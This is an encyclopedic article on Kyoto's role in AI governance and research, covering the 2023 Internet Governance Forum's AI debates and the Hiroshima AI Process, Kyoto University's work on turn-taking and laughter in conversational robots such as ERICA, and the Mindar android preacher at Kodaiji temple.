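# Kyoto in AI governance and research

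## The record of the 2023 Internet Governance Forum's AI debates

Kyoto, a city of about 1.4 million people in western Japan and the country's former imperial capital, hosted the United Nations Internet Governance Forum in October 2023, where governments and companies discussed rules for AI. Kyoto University, a national university in the city, does research on language and conversational robots, and the city and Kyoto Prefecture take part in public programmes that use AI. The debates of 2023 were mostly about generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound from patterns learned in large amounts of data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are generative AI systems trained to continue text.

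### The forum and its meeting in Kyoto

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. It came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. In Tunis, governments asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a non-binding forum for discussion. Under the forum's multistakeholder approach, governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society take part on an equal footing. According to the forum's *IGF 2023 Summary* (2023), an advisory group appointed by the Secretary-General sets the programme. Its 40 members chose from more than 800 session proposals for Kyoto. Participants do not vote on a final text, and attending creates no obligations for governments or companies.

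The meeting ran from 8 to 12 October 2023. The final UN summary gives 11,145 registrations, 6,279 people on site and 355 sessions. *Results of the Internet Governance Forum Kyoto 2023*, released by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications on 18 October 2023, gives an earlier total of "9,279 people or more", which is the on-site figure plus a round 3,000 online. This total is lower than the UN's registration figure probably because it counts participants. About 57% of those who registered came from the Asia-Pacific region, 8% from Africa and 7% from Latin America and the Caribbean. The private sector was the largest group, at 37%, and governments made up 16%.

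### What Kishida announced

Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, spoke twice on the morning of 9 October. The first speech, which the Prime Minister's Office of Japan published in *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023), did not mention AI. Kishida called the internet a foundation of democratic society, listed disinformation, cyberattacks and cybercrime among its harms, and argued that the multistakeholder approach could reduce those harms while keeping the benefits.

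The second speech opened a special session on AI. In the text from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Kishida compared generative AI to the internet in importance. He then said the government would compile an economic package by the end of the month, but he named no sum. The package would support computing capacity, foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products are built), AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms, and medical uses. Nordot, a Japanese news platform, led its report with this pledge.

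Kishida then described the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on common principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. He had proposed it at the G7 summit in Hiroshima that May, and the leaders had told their ministers to deliver results within the year. The ministers' more urgent task was to prepare the principles and code for these developers in time for an online summit in the autumn. By the end of December, they were also to write principles for everyone who makes or uses AI. Kishida said the G7 would use the forum to gather outside views for the process, and he hoped people would later remember the session as a turning point.

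Neither text for developers was final yet, and the principles for all other users of AI were further from completion. The G7 ministers (2023) had published ten possible principles on 7 September but let each jurisdiction choose laws, voluntary commitments or a mixture of the two. It was also undecided how anyone would check that a company kept to the code, and the organisers put that question to the panel.

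### How the AI session worked

The Internet Governance Forum's programme entry, *High Level Panel V* (2023), states that the session's purpose was to introduce the G7 discussions and exchange views on where AI governance should go. The introduction took up much of the time. Kishida left before the panel started. Junji Suzuki, the minister for internal affairs and communications, stayed and outlined the draft principles and code. Ema Arisa of the University of Tokyo then read out prepared questions, nearly all about these drafts, and gave the speakers a few minutes each.

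The best record is the caption transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Opening Session* (2023), though the forum warns that it is not authoritative. It contains no questions from the floor. The panelists seldom challenged one another and disagreed mostly in separate speeches, so their disagreements only become clear when the speeches are compared.

### Voluntary codes or law

The companies argued for voluntary measures on the grounds that they were already acting and that the problems were technical and urgent. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google, described a security framework for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and SynthID, a marker hidden in an image's pixels that survives changes of colour or orientation. Google had also begun to require disclosure when election advertisements used generative AI in misleading ways. Nick Clegg, Walker's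 counterpart at Meta, wanted companies and governments to agree on uniform standards for detecting AI-made images before the 2024 elections, by which time new legislation was very unlikely to be in place.

Nobody on the stage opposed law as such. Walker said companies could not do the work alone and governments had to help set the frameworks. Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, deputy secretary-general of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, came closest to a warning. He asked whether AI needed "hard rules" about its design, and how governments could answer such questions without policies that hamper progress.

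Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who runs the Philippine news site Rappler, gave the strongest reason to doubt voluntary promises, though she did not call for any particular statute. She blamed the damage done by social media on its business model, because platforms sell attention and lies hold attention better than facts do. Her first demand was an end to "surveillance for profit". A company that depends on it for revenue is unlikely to give it up by choice, so if Ressa is right about the cause, a voluntary code will not remove it.

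Other speakers wanted rules tailored to specific risks. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols and chaired the IGF's Leadership Panel, praised the European Union's effort to grade applications by risk, so that medical diagnosis gets more scrutiny than entertainment. Nezar Patria, Indonesia's vice minister for communications, said his government was trying to issue regulations on the spread of information through platforms. Denise Wong, of Singapore's media and technology regulator, proposed that officials and industry write a "shared responsibility framework" setting out what a model's developer and the firms that build on it are each responsible for.

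Cerf also raised the problem of measuring how well AI systems perform, which affects both voluntary codes and laws. An engineer who uses machine learning to cool a data centre can measure the electricity saved, but Cerf offered no comparable measure for a large language model's answer to a question. He suggested starting with safety in high-risk uses. Jun Murai of Keio University, a pioneer of the internet in Japan, recommended self-assessment backed by monitoring by an independent body.

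In its *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), the G7 asked organisations to act while governments worked on more lasting rules. This approach also helped politically. As Reuters reported when the G7 code was ready, the EU was well ahead in regulating AI while Japan and the United States preferred lighter regulation, and all three could accept a voluntary text.

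### A G7 process or a wider one

Luciano Mazza, a director at Brazil's foreign ministry, criticized the G7's position but also made the best case for it. He observed that a few companies in very few countries, most of them in the G7, had developed the large language models. Rules agreed among the G7 governments would therefore reach the main developers. Knudsen cited as a precedent the work begun under Japan's G7 presidency in 2016, which had fed into the AI principles that the much larger G20 adopted in 2019.

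Mazza, by contrast, argued that if a handful of firms build the models, other countries receive systems trained on data that reflects conditions elsewhere, and the gap between rich and poor countries widens. He wanted that gap counted as an AI risk in its own right, alongside the safety risks in the drafts, and the discussion moved "in due course" to bodies where every country has a seat. He also worried that parallel processes would produce conflicting rules.

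Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, made the most specific requests of the morning. She said 2.6 billion people were still offline and asked the G7 to write universal connectivity into the principles and code, perhaps with commitments from companies on skills and the gender gap. She also asked it to treat technical standards as a prerequisite and to use the UN as a catalyst. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had said by video that he was appointing an advisory body on AI. Wong suggested consulting the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Forum of Small States, and Patria offered Indonesia as a bridge between countries at different stages.

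Japan replied that the session was itself the outreach, and Suzuki closed by promising to "aim to reflect" the opinions he had heard. In its release of 18 October, the ministry reported that panelists from inside and outside the G7 had expressed support for the process. That is accurate, since Mazza, Patria and Wong all praised Japan's openness, but the ministry left out Mazza's request to move the discussion elsewhere. The G7 also kept control of the wording throughout, so those it consulted had less influence than they would have had as negotiators.

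### Harm from disinformation

Citing a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, Ressa said that lies spread six times faster than facts on social media. She added that Rappler's data showed lies spread even faster when mixed with fear, anger and hate. With many countries due to vote in 2024, she said democracy was in its "last two minutes", as in a basketball game.

Clegg answered that AI is also a defence. He said hate speech on Facebook had fallen by about 60% in 18 to 24 months, to one or two of every 10,000 items a user sees, and he credited AI alone. The figure is relevant to whether platforms can remove content that breaks their rules. It is weak evidence on disinformation, which is harder to define than hate speech and often breaks no rule, and it has no bearing on Ressa's point about what the platforms promote. Clegg also thought that talk of autonomous AI in the distant future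 was distracting from things the industry could do immediately, above all showing where images come from.

Most of the speakers favoured this remedy. Kishida wanted technology to confirm who had originated a piece of information, and Murai described a Japanese industry project, Originator Profile, that does this for material on the web. Wong favoured labels on AI-made content. Yet Walker, whose company had built one of the tools, conceded that "something can be authenticated and still false". A watermark can show a voter that a machine made a picture, but it doesn't help with a false sentence typed by a person, and Clegg had already excluded text from what he thought could be detected. Walker proposed teaching the public how to read such material, which was a sensible but slow answer with the elections months away.

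### The Kyoto Messages and the Policy Network on AI

The Internet Governance Forum describes the Kyoto IGF Messages as the meeting's primary outcome. Session organisers wrote down their main points, the forum's secretariat edited these into a draft, and the community could comment before publication. The Messages therefore summarise what organisers thought worth recording, and they carry a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily those of the UN.

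On AI they go a little further than most of the high-level panel did. They welcome the Hiroshima AI Process but call for principles to be put into practice. Standards and codes of conduct are important, they say, "and regulation is also necessary". They describe most AI policy discussion as taking place in the Global North and focusing on it, and ask for dialogues open to all to balance the expert groups. Much like the panel, they favour labels and detection tools to counter disinformation. More than 70 members of parliament from 38 countries met separately and called for strong legislation on the digital space and for regulatory sandboxes, in which officials first try out AI rules on a small scale.

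The forum's Policy Network on AI began work in May 2023. Over five months it held seven open online meetings, with an average of about 60 people at each, and heard from eight invited experts. Four volunteer groups drafted a report on how different countries' AI rules can work together and on AI in relation to gender, race and the environment. The network also aimed to learn from AI policies written in and for the Global South. It circulated a draft in September and discussed the finished report in Kyoto. This process collected views more thoroughly than a two-hour panel, though its audience was much smaller.

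### Whether Kyoto changed the G7 texts

The principles for developers exist in three dated versions, which allow a rough comparison before and after the Kyoto session. The first is the ministers' list of 7 September. On 13 October, four days after the session, the European Commission opened a survey on a fuller draft. The Commission's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) describes that draft as already agreed by G7 ministers for consultation. On 30 October, the G7 leaders welcomed the last version, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*.

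| | List of 7 September | Draft of 13 October | Final text of 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of principles | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Marking AI-made content | Watermarking or other techniques | Adds authentication and provenance | Adds "where technically feasible" |
| Data used for training | No separate principle | "Data input controls and audits" | "Data input measures", with protections for personal data and intellectual property |
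| Universal connectivity | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The transcript shows that the eleventh principle predates the Kyoto discussion, although it was added between the September list and the October draft. Suzuki mentioned the handling of input data before any panelist spoke, and Ema, reading out her questions, referred to "data input control measures" as something already in the drafts.

The later changes are harder to trace to the Kyoto session. The phrase "where technically feasible" fits what Clegg said about the difficulty of tracking content that is part human and part machine. But any company could have made the same point in the Commission's survey, which was open from 13 to 20 October according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles* (2023), and so could any of the governments in the negotiation. The removal of "audits" has no source in the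 Kyoto session, where Murai had asked for more outside checking.

The connectivity commitments that Bogdan-Martin requested in Kyoto are not in the principles or in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code encourages self-assessment, as Murai had, but such codes commonly do. The statement by the leaders of the G7 (2023) loosely reflects Mazza's concern. They hoped that AI would help to close digital divides, but did not mention Kyoto or the forum. The Commission's survey also did little to open the text to outside proposals. In *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, Davies proposed a principle on involving affected communities in oversight, but the final list has none.

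There is good evidence that Japan meant to consider comments made in Kyoto. JIPDEC (2023), a Japanese digital policy foundation, described a government plan to take account of views from the forum before the autumn summit. *IGF 2024 Open Forum #26 High-level review of AI governance* (2024) called the Kyoto event a multistakeholder consultation on the process. The record shows that Japan presented the drafts in Kyoto and invited comment on them, but it does not link any change of wording to what people said there. It is quite possible that private conversations had some influence that these documents do not record, but the short interval between the session and the final text makes a large effect unlikely.

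### The process after Kyoto

The code of October 2023 lists eleven actions that match the principles but give more detail. For example, developers should test whether a model lowers the barriers to making biological or chemical weapons, helps with cyberattacks, or can copy itself. On 1 December the ministers of the G7 (2023) added a twelfth principle, on responsible use and digital literacy, for everyone who makes or uses AI. They also promised a proposal for monitoring the code. They thanked "numerous stakeholders around the globe" for taking part in consultations but did not single out a meeting.

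On 2 May 2024, Kishida announced that 49 countries and regions had joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary framework for those supporting the spirit of the process (*Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, 2024). The group had 59 members by November 2025, according to *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The group's plan for 2026 consists of voluntary work such as workshops and comparisons between national rules, with Wong's agency in Singapore among the participants (the ministry's summary, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*). This gives the officials from outside the G7 part of what they had wanted, although their governments are supporting texts that the G7 wrote.

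Monitoring took the form of published self-reports. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) describes the pilot that the OECD ran in 2024, during Italy's G7 presidency. The OECD opened the full scheme in February 2025. Organisations answer structured questions about each of the code's eleven actions. Nineteen took part in the first batch, which the OECD published in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the initial round. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, a reposted OECD release, names participants including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and the Japanese firms NTT and Fujitsu. The OECD (2026) launched a revised version on 2 June 2026 and asked for reports by 1 September for its next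 review. Taking part is voluntary, and organisations choose what to disclose. The reports make companies' practices easier to compare, but they are far from the independent monitoring that Murai described.

The forum's own future was also in question in Kyoto. Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general responsible for it, told the opening ceremony that the General Assembly would review its mandate in 2025, twenty years after the Tunis summit. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #166 Review of IGF2023 Kyoto and road for WSIS+20* (2024) summarises a December 2024 session in which participants looked back at the Kyoto meeting. They credited the forum with open dialogue and said stable funding remained a problem. The General Assembly concluded the review in December 2025 and made the forum permanent.

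## Laboratory research on language and conversational robots at Kyoto University

Language research at Kyoto University began decades before the chatbots that delegates discussed at the 2023 forum. Most of the recent work is experimental, with published designs and numbers, so readers can check how far the results support the claims.

### Translation by example and what replaced it

Early machine translation systems analysed a sentence's grammar with hand-written rules and built the translation from that analysis. Makoto Nagao, an electrical engineer at Kyoto University, thought this could not work well between languages as different as Japanese and English. In *A Framework of a Mechanical Translation between Japanese and English by Analogy*, Nagao (1984) proposed that a computer should translate more like a beginning language learner, who remembers a similar sentence and swaps some of its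 words.

Suppose the dictionary entry for "eat" contains the sentence "A man eats vegetables" and its translation, *Hito wa yasai o taberu*. To translate "He eats potatoes", the system finds this stored sentence and looks up the words that differ in a thesaurus. The thesaurus groups "he" with "man" and "potatoes" with "vegetables", so the system replaces those two words in the Japanese sentence, which gives *Kare wa jagaimo o taberu*. "Acid eats metal" fails this check, which is the correct result because Japanese uses a different verb for corrosion. Once someone adds that sentence and its translation, the system can also translate "Sulphuric acid eats iron".

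Such a system was attractive because anyone could improve it by adding examples, without a new theory of grammar. Nagao remarked that linguistic theories come and go within a few years, while the way people use words changes slowly. But the system depended on its thesaurus, and he found the existing ones old and unsatisfactory. He was still building the system and gave no test results.

Sadao Kurohashi, who studied under Nagao, later developed widely used tools for analysing Japanese text. Japanese writing has no spaces between words, so a program called JUMAN first split each sentence into words, and another called KNP identified which phrases depended on which. Translation and search programs could then use the result. Large language models have made both steps unnecessary for most purposes, because they translate raw text or answer questions about it directly. In 2023 Kurohashi became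 director of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, where he started LLM-jp, a joint project of universities and companies to build open Japanese language models.

### Why timing is hard for a machine

Language models now write much of what Kyoto's robots say, but a robot must also speak at the right time. This timing is a main research subject of Tatsuya Kawahara's group at the university's Graduate School of Informatics. The group's best-known robot is ERICA, an android (a robot built to look like a person) developed with the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro.

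Adults usually answer each other within a few hundred milliseconds. That is too fast for someone who waits for silence before preparing to speak, so people probably predict when the other person will finish. A simple robot replies after a fixed silence, often half a second or a second. If the wait is short, the robot interrupts people who have paused to think, and if it is long, every reply comes late.

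Listeners also make short sounds, which researchers call backchannels, while the other person is still talking. In Japanese these include *un* and *hai*, which listeners use to tell the speaker to go on, and *hee*, which is closer to "wow". A robot has to produce backchannels at the right moment without taking over the conversation, and *hee* also has to fit what the speaker has just said.

Laughter is harder still, because people laugh when embarrassed as well as when amused, and they also laugh at machines. A workshop report, *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, gives the invented example of a customer who orders a vegan bean burger and laughs when the system asks whether a "vegan beef burger" is correct. The laugh means no, and a robot that just laughed along would miss this.

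### Teaching ERICA to laugh back

Inoue, Lala and Kawahara (2022), in *Can a robot laugh with you?*, avoided the problem of understanding jokes by having the robot laugh only after the user did. They trained the system on 82 speed-dating conversations of 10 to 15 minutes between male participants from the university and ERICA, whose voice and gestures came from an actress in another room. The system makes three decisions:

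1. It checks whether the user's utterance ended in a laugh. Its F1 score, which combines how many detections were correct with how many laughs it found, was 82.6%.
2. It predicts whether to laugh back, using only the sound of the user's laugh. Here the F1 score was 30.3%, against 16.2% for random guessing.
3. It chooses between a cheerful "mirthful" laugh and a quieter "social" one. The average F1 score for the two types was 70.2%, against 50% for guessing.

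The model was clearly weakest at deciding whether to laugh back. In the training conversations, the actresses had laughed back after 268 of 1,657 suitable laughs, or about one in six. When the model chose to laugh, an actress had done so in only about one case in five, though some of its other laughs may have been acceptable even where the actress stayed silent. Choosing the type of laugh was also partly a matter of taste, since all five annotators agreed on fewer than half of the 268 examples.

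To test the whole system, Inoue and colleagues recorded four conversations between a man and ERICA, lasting from 1 minute 21 seconds to 3 minutes 17 seconds. They edited the recordings to make two comparison versions, one in which the robot never laughed and one in which it gave a social laugh every time the man laughed. Between 30 and 41 online workers rated all three versions of each conversation on scales from 1 to 7.

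| Average rating | Selective laughter | No laughter | Always a social laugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.61 | 4.30 | 4.53 |
| Naturalness | 4.01 | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Human likeness | 4.36 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Understanding | 4.39 | 3.92 | 4.24 |

The selective system had the best average on every scale, but the margins were small and the results varied between conversations. In the longest one, with 12 user laughs, it scored significantly higher than the silent version on all four scales. In another, raters preferred the version that always laughed, giving it 4.93 for empathy against 4.30. *A generative framework for conversational laughter* (2023) credits the Kyoto team with solving the problem of when to laugh, which seems generous given that result. It does not credit them with solving how to laugh, since the robot picked a recorded laugh at random from the chosen type.

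The system with laughter understood the speaker no better than the silent one, since it decided when to laugh without using the speaker's words, yet raters scored it higher for understanding. Ratings like these measure the impression a robot gives, which matters if the aim is a robot that people find pleasant to talk to. They are much weaker evidence of whether it has followed the conversation.

The raters also listened to conversations they had not taken part in. Only two men did the talking, one of them Inoue himself, and neither could react to the laughs that the team later added or removed. A study of this kind can show that one short recording sounds better than another. Researchers would need to follow the same people through repeated conversations to learn whether someone would confide in ERICA, or still like its laugh after a month.

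### Predicting the next two seconds

Much of the group's recent work uses voice activity projection, a method that Erik Ekstedt and Gabriel Skantze developed at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. The model takes audio of both speakers on separate channels and predicts only who will be speaking and when. Other software handles the words.

*Yeah, Un, Oh* (Inoue, Lala and colleagues, 2024) explains how the model divides the next two seconds into four intervals: 0 to 200 milliseconds, 200 to 600, 600 to 1,200 and 1,200 to 2,000. In each interval, each of the two speakers is either talking or silent. That makes eight yes-or-no predictions and 2⁸ = 256 possible outcomes, and the model gives each outcome a probability. Because each outcome covers both speakers, the model can represent overlaps and shared silences as well as simple changes of speaker.

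Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira (2026), in *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation*, give an example that helps to show how a robot could use this. The robot asks where a visitor would like to go, and the visitor replies, "McDonald's would be nice." Halfway through the reply, the visitor keeps talking in the most likely outcomes, so the robot waits. Near the last word, it becomes more likely, for example, that the visitor will talk for another 200 milliseconds and stop, and that the robot will talk from 600 milliseconds onwards. With 1 for talking and 0 for silence, that outcome is 1000 for the visitor and 0011 for the robot.

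The software combines the probabilities of all 256 outcomes into two estimates of who will be talking, one for the next 600 milliseconds and one for the rest of the two seconds. When the short-term estimate shows clearly enough that the visitor is about to finish, the robot starts its reply. The version the group has used in robots repeats this calculation ten times a second.

### Extending the method in the laboratory

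In *Yeah, Un, Oh*, Inoue and colleagues adapted the same model to predict backchannels. They used 109 conversations of seven to eight minutes in which students and older adults talked about their experiences while actresses listened and responded through ERICA. They trained the model first on about 35 hours of general conversation with the android and then on 11,371 backchannels, keeping others for testing. Its F1 score for timing was 42.9%, compared with 36.4% for a simpler model and 13.8% for one that always predicted a backchannel. It predicted the "go on" type better (38.1%) than reactions like "wow" (31.8%).

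These scores are low partly because backchannels are optional. Predicting *un* where an actress said nothing counts as an error, although a speaker might not have minded. The sensible next step would be to let people talk to the system, which the team planned but had not yet done. *Multilingual and Continuous Backchannel Prediction* (Inoue, Elmers and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to English and Chinese. A single model trained on about 300 hours of conversation in the three languages matched or beat models trained on only one.

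People also differ in how quickly they like to talk. In *Prompt-Guided Turn-Taking Prediction*, Inoue, Elmers and colleagues (2025) added written instructions such as "faster" or "calmer" to the model, which they trained and tested on 953.5 hours of Japanese dialogue. When both speakers fell silent, the model predicted whether the other speaker would talk next with 79.8% accuracy with instructions and 77.2% without them.

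That gain is less impressive than it looks, because the instructions may have given the model being tested hints about the timing it had to predict. The recordings came without instructions, so the team had a language model write them from the start and end times of the speech in each 20-second excerpt, including the test excerpts. Better evidence that the instructions work comes from an example in which the team swapped the "fast" and "calm" instructions but left the user's recorded speech unchanged, and the model predicted fewer turns for the robot. The team did not test whether users would like the difference.

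### Trials in shopping malls

Working with researchers from the Tokyo internet company CyberAgent, the group has also tested its turn-taking software outside the laboratory. In *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots* (2025), Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues retrained the model on about 161 hours of dialogue with background noise added. The retrained model performed slightly worse on clean recordings but much better on noisy ones. In February 2025 they then installed it in Sota, a 30-centimetre humanoid robot that gave directions in a mall in Suita, Osaka Prefecture.

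On one day the robot used Google's online speech recognition to tell when a visitor had finished speaking, and on the other it used voice activity projection, with Google's service as a fallback. The robot's average reply time fell from 2.14 to 1.15 seconds. Voice activity projection triggered about half of the replies, and those took 0.71 seconds on average. Visitors also answered faster, in 2.35 seconds instead of 2.61.

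Fifteen visitors rated each system. They gave the faster robot 6.13 out of 7 for smooth conversation and the slower one 4.67, and also rated the faster robot higher for ease of use and for meeting expectations. Ratings did not differ significantly on the other 12 questions, including satisfaction and whether visitors would use the robot again. With 15 questions, one or two may show a difference by chance, and none of the three results would pass the strictest common correction for this. Visitors in both groups talked to the robot for just under a minute and spoke over it about equally often.

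The trial was a quasi-experiment, meaning that visitors were not randomly assigned to the systems. Since each system ran on a single day, differences in the crowd or the noise could have affected the ratings. The gain in speed is much more convincing, because it is large and follows directly from how the system works. The robot also ignored its microphone while talking, so visitors could not interrupt it, and the trial did not test the sort of overlapping conversation that the model can in principle predict.

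Okafuji and colleagues improved the design in January 2026. They tested three versions of a guide robot in a mall over three weekdays, randomly assigning which version ran at each time. All three used voice activity projection, so the trial compared ways of handling the wait while a language model generated the answer. One version stayed silent, another said a stock phrase such as "I see", and the new one prepared a short phrase that fitted the request. In the McDonald's example, it could begin with "The burger shop, ..." before giving directions.

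| Version | Conversations | Average wait for first words | Average gap before the main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 47 | 2.45 seconds | Not applicable |
| Stock phrase | 52 | 0.94 seconds | 0.74 seconds |
| Phrase fitted to the request | 75 | 1.15 seconds | 0.43 seconds |

The fitted phrase came slightly later than the stock phrase but left a shorter gap before the answer. Visitors did not necessarily get their directions sooner, because the gap starts only when the opening phrase ends and the phrases can differ in length. The researchers judged that 20 of 251 fitted phrases disrupted the conversation. One visitor asked for directions to the clothing shop Uniqlo and heard, "Are you looking for something?"

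Thirty people rated each version, twice as many as in the 2025 trial, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Okafuji and colleagues rightly warn that this does not prove the versions were equally good. The robot started speaking about one and a half seconds sooner with a stock phrase than with silence, but visitors did not clearly prefer the faster version. The higher ratings from 2025 therefore look like weaker evidence that people value speed for its own sake.

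### ERICA at the Osaka Expo

In August 2025, the Kyoto group and Osaka University showed ERICA to a larger audience for six days at the World Expo in Osaka. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports 513 conversations, probably far more than any laboratory study could hold in that time. Visitors came alone or in pairs. In the two-person version, ERICA listened to each visitor for about a minute and then used GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to ask how they felt about what the other had said.

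In one conversation, a woman complained about the heat and the queues, and her mother thanked her for bringing her. ERICA asked the daughter what she thought of that, and she replied that she didn't usually say so, but her mother was great. The example shows that a well-placed question can start an exchange between two people. But Lala and colleagues chose it themselves, and for privacy reasons they collected no data at the Expo that would show how typical it was. Based on their observations, they reported that speech recognition worked in most cases.

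The team also showed two small mobile robots called Teleco. One was a cybernetic avatar, a robot that a person operates remotely, and the other spoke by itself when the operator pressed a button for support. Some visitors talked to the second robot, but its microphone was not in use, so it stayed silent and the conversation stalled.

Lala and colleagues acknowledged that neither system could yet manage a real group conversation, in which a robot must work out who is speaking to whom. In *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025), Elmers, Inoue and colleagues had begun to address part of this problem by training voice activity projection on Japanese conversations between three people. Their models beat the baseline, but accuracy depended on the type of conversation. A third speaker also makes the task much larger, because the same four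 intervals would give 2¹², or 4,096, possible outcomes.

### How robots and people might come to share symbols

Tadahiro Taniguchi, who moved to Kyoto University from Ritsumeikan University, studies how a shared language could arise in the first place, whereas Kawahara's robots use a language that people already share. Taniguchi's theory, collective predictive coding, treats a language as something a group builds together so that its members can better predict what they sense. Each member sees only part of the world, and words let them combine what they have learned.

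Researchers test the idea with the Metropolis-Hastings naming game, which *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) describes. Two artificial agents observe the same object, and each forms its own internal description of it. One agent, the speaker, proposes a sign for the object. The other, the listener, compares how well the proposed sign and its own current sign fit its internal description.

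The listener always accepts the proposed sign if it fits at least as well as the current one. If it fits less well, the listener accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the proposed sign's fit to the current sign's. For example, if the proposed sign makes the listener's description half as probable as the current sign does, the listener has a 50% chance of accepting it. After accepting a sign, the listener updates its own model. Nobody tells the agents which sign is correct, and neither can observe the other's internal state, but over many rounds they can settle on a common vocabulary.

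*From joint attention to shared symbols* (2026) tested the game on a small artificial problem and on images. Agents that played it agreed on words more often and recovered the objects' true categories better than agents in the control conditions. In the artificial problem, they also had lower free energy, a measure of how poorly a model accounts for sensory input. This supports the theory's claim that agreeing on words and modelling the world well go together. But sorting objects into categories is a small part of language, and the result doesn't show whether a robot and a person could develop new words together in ordinary life.

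Taniguchi's group is also applying the theory to robots that work in teams. Kyoto University's *フィジカルAI、VLA、集合的予測符号化による「超ダイバーシティCA環境」の実現* (2025), a recruitment notice for the group, describes a plan for one operator to run 100 cybernetic avatars of at least ten types, with the machines doing 99% of the work autonomously. The group aims to demonstrate complex tasks at 90% autonomy in 2028, and the project runs until November 2029.

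## Field studies and project reports on Buddhist chatbots and robots

Two Kyoto projects use machines to give religious advice, which is much harder to check than a mall robot's directions. Kodaiji, a Zen temple founded in 1606, has had an android preacher called Mindar since 2019. At Kyoto University, Seiji Kumagai, a professor of Buddhist studies, leads a group that builds chatbots based on scripture. Psychologists have studied how visitors react to Mindar, but the evidence on Kumagai's systems comes mostly from the team's own announcements and from journalists.

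### Mindar and its sermon

Mindar represents Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, a being who gives up personal nirvana to help others. The temple developed it with Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University, who also worked on ERICA. Mindar is 195 centimetres tall and has silicone skin on its face and hands, but the temple left most of the metal and wiring visible. It can move its head, hands and upper body but cannot walk. *The Android and the Fax* (Baffelli, 2021) puts the cost of the project at about 50 million yen (just over €400,000), half of it for the robot. The Taipei Times reported almost US$1 million, roughly twice as much.

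The sermon lasts 25 minutes and explains the Heart Sutra, a short scripture about emptiness, in everyday Japanese with English and Chinese subtitles. During the sermon, Mindar turns to answer recorded questions from temple staff, who are projected on the walls. Its answers are recorded too. Junior priests supply the words and movements, and a computer synchronises the projections with the robot. The audience can't ask it questions, which is presumably why AFP, in *AI robot monk unveiled in Japan* (2026), described Mindar as a "non-AI android".

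Tensho Goto, the temple's head priest, wants Mindar to reach young people who think of temples as places for funerals. He sees the android as a new form of Kannon rather than a statue, because in the Lotus Sutra Kannon takes thirty-three forms to help different people. He accepts that a machine has no soul but told the Taipei Times that this doesn't matter, because Buddhism is about following a path. He hopes AI will one day let the robot answer questions and grow in wisdom, which it cannot yet do.

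Some visitors thought it wrong for a robot to preach in a temple. Others could not see it as Kannon, thought the event felt staged, or wished they could ask questions. Goto told Baffelli that foreigners were the harshest critics and that they compared Mindar to Frankenstein's monster, while Japanese visitors had grown up with friendly robots in comics and cartoons. The critics have some support in the temple's own script, in which Mindar tells its audience that a robot cannot suffer and so can never have a sympathetic heart.

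Baffelli, who studies Japanese religion at the University of Manchester, found that the press had mainly asked whether the android could change Buddhism's old-fashioned image. Her visit in January 2020 suggests that the android plays a smaller role. Tourists were queuing for the main temple, but only about ten people came to the sermons, which visitors had to book by fax. She also distrusts the common media story that the Japanese have a special spiritual bond with machines. She argues, following the historian Yulia Frumer, that roboticists deliberately designed robots to seem friendly, and that this history explains people's reactions better than a timeless national character.

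Visitors' comments from the spring of 2019 were mostly favourable, and several visitors wrote that they felt calm. Baffelli warns against generalising from so few reactions. People who book a robot's sermon and then write about it are also likely to be more interested than most.

### Donations at Kodaiji

In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) looked at what visitors did as well as what they said. They theorize that people trust preachers partly because preachers make sacrifices, such as celibacy, that would be pointless if they did not believe. A robot makes no such sacrifices, so people should trust its sermon less.

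For six weeks during the pandemic, when Japan had closed its borders to tourists, research assistants surveyed 422 people leaving two neighbouring buildings at Kodaiji. Mindar preached in one building and a human priest in the other, and none of those surveyed had seen both. The analysis left out 24 people who had come specially to see Mindar. Each of the other 398 received 1,000 yen (about US$8) for taking part and could donate any of it to the temple.

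Of those who heard the human priest, 80% gave something, compared with 68% of those who heard Mindar. The share who gave the full 1,000 yen did not differ significantly between the groups.

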